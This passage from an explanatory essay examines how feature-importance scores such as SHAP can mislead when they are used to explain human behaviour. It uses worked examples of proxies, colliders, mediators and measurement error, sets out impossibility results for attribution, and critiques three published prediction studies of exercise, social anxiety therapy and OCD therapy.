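Del Giudice gives two reasons. The first is that a model that predicts well is often deliberately wrong. Suppose that in Anna's population a fourth attribute, an untidy desk, adds 0.3 hours per standard deviation and is unrelated to the other three. Leaving it out of a regression adds 0.3² = 0.09 squared hours to the prediction error. Including it requires estimating its weight, and with 80 people the error in that estimate adds about 16/80 = 0.2. The false model therefore predicts better, and an importance ranking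 based on it gives the desk zero importance. With 800 people, estimating the weight adds only 0.02, so the true model predicts better. Very flexible models can avoid this bias, but they are usually too complicated to serve as an explanation.

Del Giudice's clearest example is a 2019 study in which Luo and colleagues predicted people's sex from the shape of the cortex with 97% accuracy. Their method assumed that only a few features matter, so it produced a map with a few scattered regions. They described these regions as the main differences between male and female brains.

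The second ground is that equally accurate models can be wrong in different ways and so suggest conflicting explanations, as the three teams' rules did. Del Giudice infers that disagreement between models is also weak evidence about people. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett had argued that emotions have no fixed signature in the brain, partly because the patterns that distinguished emotions in one study did not replicate in others. Del Giudice replies that such patterns would vary between studies even if the signatures were real, especially with samples of 10 to 48 people.

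Del Giudice considers it legitimate to explain behaviour with a predictive model when there is reason to think that the model's assumptions match the behaviour. For example, a method that keeps few attributes can explain behaviour well if few attributes matter. Researchers can also fit one model for prediction and another for explanation, then investigate where the results differ. In one such comparison of brain structure, some regions helped a flexible model to tell the sexes apart but showed no significant sex difference in a standard linear model. Those regions may take part in interactions that the linear model missed. Both approaches still require causal reasoning.

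### Importance as a source of hypotheses

A common defence is that importance scores only suggest hypotheses, which later studies can test. For example, *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* compares neural networks trained on two datasets of people's choices between gambles. It uses SHAP to find which properties of a gamble made the networks' predictions differ, then looks for patterns in those scores that might explain the difference.

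In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) reject this defence for most current methods. They point out that SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and integrated gradients can all give high scores to suppressors, which have no relation to the outcome. A researcher who follows the ranking may therefore test attributes that cannot affect the outcome.

That is a good reason not to believe an untested hypothesis, but a weaker reason not to generate one. A list of ten attributes with five false leads is still useful if the tests are easy to run and a plain table of correlations would have missed some of the other five. This defence fails if nobody runs the tests, or if they use the same people whose data produced the ranking. It also does not cover a paper that gives advice based on the ranking without testing it.

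### How a non-cause can rank high and a cause low

Small causal diagrams show what can go wrong even with unlimited data and a perfectly fitted linear model. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first changes the second.

| Diagram | Attribute | Weight in the best model (hours per standard deviation) | Hours added by really raising it by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
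| phone checking ← boredom → hours | phone checking | 2.4 | 0 |
| impulsivity → hours → guilt | guilt | 1.7 | 0 |
| impulsivity → hours → guilt | impulsivity | 1 | 2 |
| hours → counselling ← parental pressure | parental pressure | −1 | 0 |
| insomnia → tiredness → hours | insomnia | 0 | 2.4 |

Phone checking is a proxy for boredom, which the researchers did not measure. Boredom adds 3 hours per standard deviation and correlates at 0.8 with phone checking. Phone checking therefore gets a weight of 3 · 0.8 = 2.4, although taking away someone's phone would change neither their boredom nor their hours.

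Guilt is a consequence of putting off work, but it can predict the hours put off better than a cause does. Suppose impulsivity adds 2 hours per standard deviation, everything else that affects the hours has a variance of 4, and the guilt score equals the hours plus error with a variance of 4. In the best model, guilt ranks first because it is a rough measure of the hours themselves. Including it lowers the weight of impulsivity, the real cause, from 2 to 1. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where treating a symptom can change a model's prediction without changing the condition that produces the symptom.

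Counselling is a collider, meaning that two arrows point into it. Students go to a counsellor because they procrastinate or because their parents press them to. Parental pressure has no effect on the hours in this example. But of two students who go equally often, the one under more pressure has probably procrastinated less, so the model gives pressure a negative weight. (The numbers are based on hours with a variance of 4, and on counselling equal to the hours plus twice the pressure plus error with a variance of 4.) The same distortion can arise when counselling is not in the table, if researchers recruit their participants at the counselling centre.

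Insomnia affects the outcome only through a mediator, tiredness. Once the model includes the tiredness score, insomnia adds nothing to the prediction and gets a weight of zero, even though curing it would help. The simulations by Flaxman and colleagues, described earlier, produced the same two errors.

Researchers have to propose a causal diagram before they choose the attributes, because the remedies depend on it. They can leave out anything that the behaviour may have produced, such as guilt recorded at the end of the week. They should also leave out tiredness if they want to estimate the whole effect of insomnia. They can estimate the effect insomnia has apart from tiredness by including tiredness, provided that nothing unmeasured affects both tiredness and the hours.

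### Measurement error on either side of the model

A well-measured attribute can outrank an equally important one that researchers measured badly. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between people. Let two independent causes each add 2 hours per standard deviation, and let their questionnaires have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. For standardised scores, the best weight is

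weight = √reliability · true effect

which gives 1.90 and 1.41 hours, in proportion 0.95 to 0.71. Permutation importance squares the difference, giving 7.2 and 4.0. More people would make these unequal values more precise without making them equal.

Measurement error also raises the importance of proxies. Suppose the researchers in the boredom example now measure both boredom and phone checking. With a perfect boredom score, boredom gets a weight of 3 and phone checking gets 0. If the boredom questionnaire has a reliability of 0.5 and the phone records its own use exactly, boredom gets 1.1 and phone checking 1.8. Phone checking then ranks first because it measures boredom more accurately than the questionnaire does. Studies that combine sensor data with single survey questions run this risk.

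Noise in the outcome instead makes predictions less accurate. In *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions*, Gell, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) added random noise to three reliable measures from a study of 550 adults. Without added noise, predictions from brain scans explained 23% of the variance in overall cognition, 22% in acquired knowledge and 19% in grip strength. When reliability fell from about 0.9 to 0.6, these figures dropped to 12%, 10% and 10%. Chance also affected the results more. At a reliability of 0.46, the variance explained in grip strength ranged from −1% to 12% depending on the random noise added, which could lead to opposite conclusions about whether prediction works.

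The pattern also held for real measures, with reliability correlating with accuracy at 0.62 across 36 behavioural measures in one dataset and 0.65 across 17 in another. Larger samples only partly made up for noise. A sample of 652 people whose recorded ages had a reliability of 0.81 gave about the same accuracy as the full sample of thousands with a reliability of 0.49. Many behavioural measures have reliabilities no higher than 0.49. Gell and colleagues cite a review of 36 self-regulation tasks whose median reliability was 0.61 in earlier studies and 0.31 in newly collected data.

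Random noise in the outcome makes every attribute's weight harder to estimate, though it does not favour one attribute over another. If people in Anna's population report their hours with a reliability of 0.6, the variance that the attributes can't predict rises from 16 to about 37. The best possible model then explains 29% of the variance instead of 49%. With 80 people, the standard error of impulsivity's weight rises from 0.75 to 1.14, and it would take about 185 people to bring it back to 0.75. Low accuracy can therefore mean either that the traits hardly matter or that the researchers measured the behaviour poorly, and the ranking looks equally unstable in both cases.

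### When an attribution cannot show the effect of a change

Even a question about the model alone can be beyond an attribution. If Anna's impulsivity has an attribution of 4 hours, it seems natural to conclude that the model would predict fewer hours if she were slightly less impulsive. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that this kind of inference can be no better than random guessing. Their result has three conditions:

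- The method is complete, which is another name for the efficiency axiom: the attributions add up to the whole difference being explained.
- The method satisfies the linearity axiom, so in a sum of separate curves, one per attribute, each attribute gets the score its curve would get alone.
- The type of model is moderately rich, so that it can behave one way near the person and another way elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition, while weighted sums do not.

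Integrated gradients and the usual marginal version of SHAP meet the first two conditions. For a sum of curves, the only attribution that meets both is the height of the attribute's curve at Anna's score minus its average height in the background. The curve's height does not show whether it is rising or falling at her score. The table shows two networks that training could have produced, with distractibility and sleep held at their averages.

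| Impulsivity | First network (hours) | Second network (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average person) | 10 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 15 |
| 1 (Anna) | 14 | 14 |

Relative to the average person, Anna's impulsivity has an attribution of 4 hours in both networks. Lowering her impulsivity to 0.75 reduces the first network's prediction by an hour and raises the second's by an hour. Any rule that infers the direction of this change from the attribution alone gives the same answer for both networks, so it is wrong about one of them.

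An ordinary interaction is enough to cause this problem, even if the second network looks contrived. In the invented network with the false interaction, if Clara kept her distractibility of −2 but had an impulsivity of 1, her impulsivity would get a Shapley value of 0 compared with the average person. But the slope for impulsivity at those scores is −2, so the network would predict more hours if she became less impulsive.

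The theorem shows that attributions can mislead, but not how often they do. In a plain weighted sum, the slope follows directly from the attribution and the person's distance from the baseline. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found the failure in neural networks trained on real data. A researcher who has only the attributions can't tell whether they are misleading.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops the theorem's completeness condition as too restrictive but keeps linearity. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for explaining language models, has neither property, so the theorem does not cover it. However, its scores can only be compared with each other, because adding the same number to all of them changes nothing in the method. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated attributes.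 It also proves that attributions to groups can succeed where attributions to single attributes fail.

The direct solution is to change Anna's score and run the model again. A single run at 0.75 distinguishes the two networks in the table. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that brute-force querying of this kind can outperform SHAP and integrated gradients once the researcher has specified exactly which change is of interest. Trying five other values for each of ten attributes takes 50 runs, and trying every pair of changes takes 1,125. The question has to be specific because trying every combination of changes to all ten attributes would take almost 10 million runs.

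Querying the model shows what it would predict for changed scores, as long as those scores still resemble those of real people, but it can't show what the person would do. In the guilt example, a query would correctly show that lowering the guilt score by 2 points lowers the predicted hours by 1, even though the person's actual hours would stay the same.

### Three published studies

Cui and Yin examined why some students who intend to exercise don't do so. Bukhari, Rosenfield and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which patients would improve in therapy (*Predicting treatment response to cognitive behavior therapy in social anxiety disorder*), as did Tochadse, Klawohn and colleagues (2026) (*Evaluating clinical and neuroimaging predictors for cognitive-behavioral therapy outcome in obsessive-compulsive disorder*). Balanced accuracy, in the last column, is the average of the accuracies for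 the two outcomes, so guessing gives 50%.

| | Exercise | Social anxiety | Obsessive-compulsive disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,866 students | 157 patients | 119 patients |
| Attributes | 23 | 369 | 31, plus brain scans for some patients |
| Outcome | under 150 minutes of exercise a week despite a strong intention | fall in the anxiety score | few symptoms left after therapy (remission) |
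| Best result | 77% correct | about 26% of variance | 66% balanced accuracy |
| Simple comparison | 56% for the same answer every time | 33% for the first anxiety score alone, without held-out testing | 50% for guessing |
| Importance | average absolute SHAP in a random forest | SHAP in four models, weighted by their accuracy | average absolute SHAP on held-out patients, in four models |

**Exercise.** Cui and Yin surveyed students once, through TikTok. Their forest was right for 77.0% of the test students and logistic regression for 74.9%. With a quarter of the sample held out, the forest was right about ten more students out of 466. If the two models disagreed about 60 students, for example, the forest would have been right about 35 of them and the regression about 25, a split that could easily arise by chance. Cui and Yin nevertheless take the regression's lower score as a sign of "strong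 nonlinearity" in what causes the gap.

Perceived barriers ranked first by SHAP. For this attribute, students reported whether they had no suitable facilities nearby and whether they could not find a suitable way to exercise. A student who doesn't exercise may never have looked for either, or may report a barrier as an excuse, so the lack of exercise could be the cause of the reported barrier. The study also included only students with strong intentions to exercise. In the theory it uses, attitudes and social norms both shape intentions, so intention is a collider, and selecting on it can distort how these attributes relate to each other and to exercise.

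The attribute that ranked last combined two questions, one about ageing and one about whether the student's daily exercise meets the standard. The exercise question nearly restates the outcome, so honest and accurate answers to it should have been the best predictor in the table. The attribute's score near zero suggests that students answered this question unreliably or understood it differently, or that combining it with the unrelated question about ageing obscured their answers.

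Cui and Yin claim much more than a one-time survey can support. They call barriers the factor with the greatest influence and advise universities to start by removing them. They also trained a small decision tree, found barriers at the top, and concluded that "college students first consider perceived barriers to exercise when making decisions". But the order of splits in a tree does not show the order in which a student thinks. The finding is still worth testing as a hypothesis. If better facilities could cut the share of students with a gap from 56% to 46%, an experiment that randomly gave half the students access would need about 780 students, fewer than half the number surveyed.

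**Social anxiety.** Bukhari and colleagues tested their models more carefully, on 1,000 random splits, holding out a fifth of the patients each time. With all the variables, the four models explained a median of 16% to 27% of the variance in improvement. The best model's results on individual splits mostly fell between 3% and 39%. The SHAP rankings differed between models, but questions from the main anxiety scale ranked high in most of them. Bukhari and colleagues rightly attribute these differences to how the algorithms work, not to anything about the patients.

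The difficulty lies in the outcome, which is the anxiety score before therapy minus the score after it. The first score is therefore part of what the models had to predict. If the two scores have the same spread and a correlation of c, the first score accounts for this share of the variance in improvement:

(1 − c)/2

At a correlation of 0.5, the share is 25%, about what the models achieved. It would be 10% even if nobody's true anxiety changed and the scale had a reliability of 0.8, because people who score high by chance tend to score lower the next time. Bukhari and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may have favoured the first score. Their table of correlations implies that this score alone accounts for 33% of the variance in the full sample. (The table gives the same numbers for correlations and explained variance, but the correlations in the text show that they are explained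 variance.) A rule with one attribute usually loses little accuracy on new people, so it is unclear what the other 368 variables contributed, although the paper reports that adding subscales and single questions improved prediction.

Most of the paper's claims are about prediction, which the design supports. The suggestion that the approach "can help clinicians guide in treatment selection" goes beyond this. Everyone in the study received the same type of therapy, so the data can't show whether a patient benefited from it, would have improved anyway, or would have done better on medication. The paper lists the missing comparison group as a limitation.

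**Obsessive-compulsive disorder.** Tochadse and colleagues had the weakest predictions and, for the most part, the most careful wording. Models that used all the clinical attributes predicted remission with a balanced accuracy of 64% to 66%, which was not statistically significant. Predictions of response, defined as a fall of at least 35% in the symptom score, were at chance level. Brain scans did not improve either prediction. The significance test used single test folds of about 17 patients each, so it could easily have missed a modest real effect. Tochadse and colleagues warn that their study had little statistical power.

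They computed SHAP values only for held-out patients and state that the rankings are "for descriptive transparency only". But they go beyond this when they call the top rank of executive functioning in one model "a finding of potential clinical interest", and when they describe fatigability and education as among the more stable predictors of response, an outcome the models could not predict.

The ranking also depended on how the researchers defined success. Symptom severity before therapy was among the top attributes for remission but at the bottom for response. Remission required a final score below 12. A patient who goes from 14 to 11 is in remission after a fall of only 21%, while one who goes from 30 to 15 has halved their symptoms but is not in remission. Tochadse and colleagues point out that severity helps to predict remission partly because it measures how far a patient starts from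 the cut-off. Seven of their patients reached remission without meeting the criterion for response.
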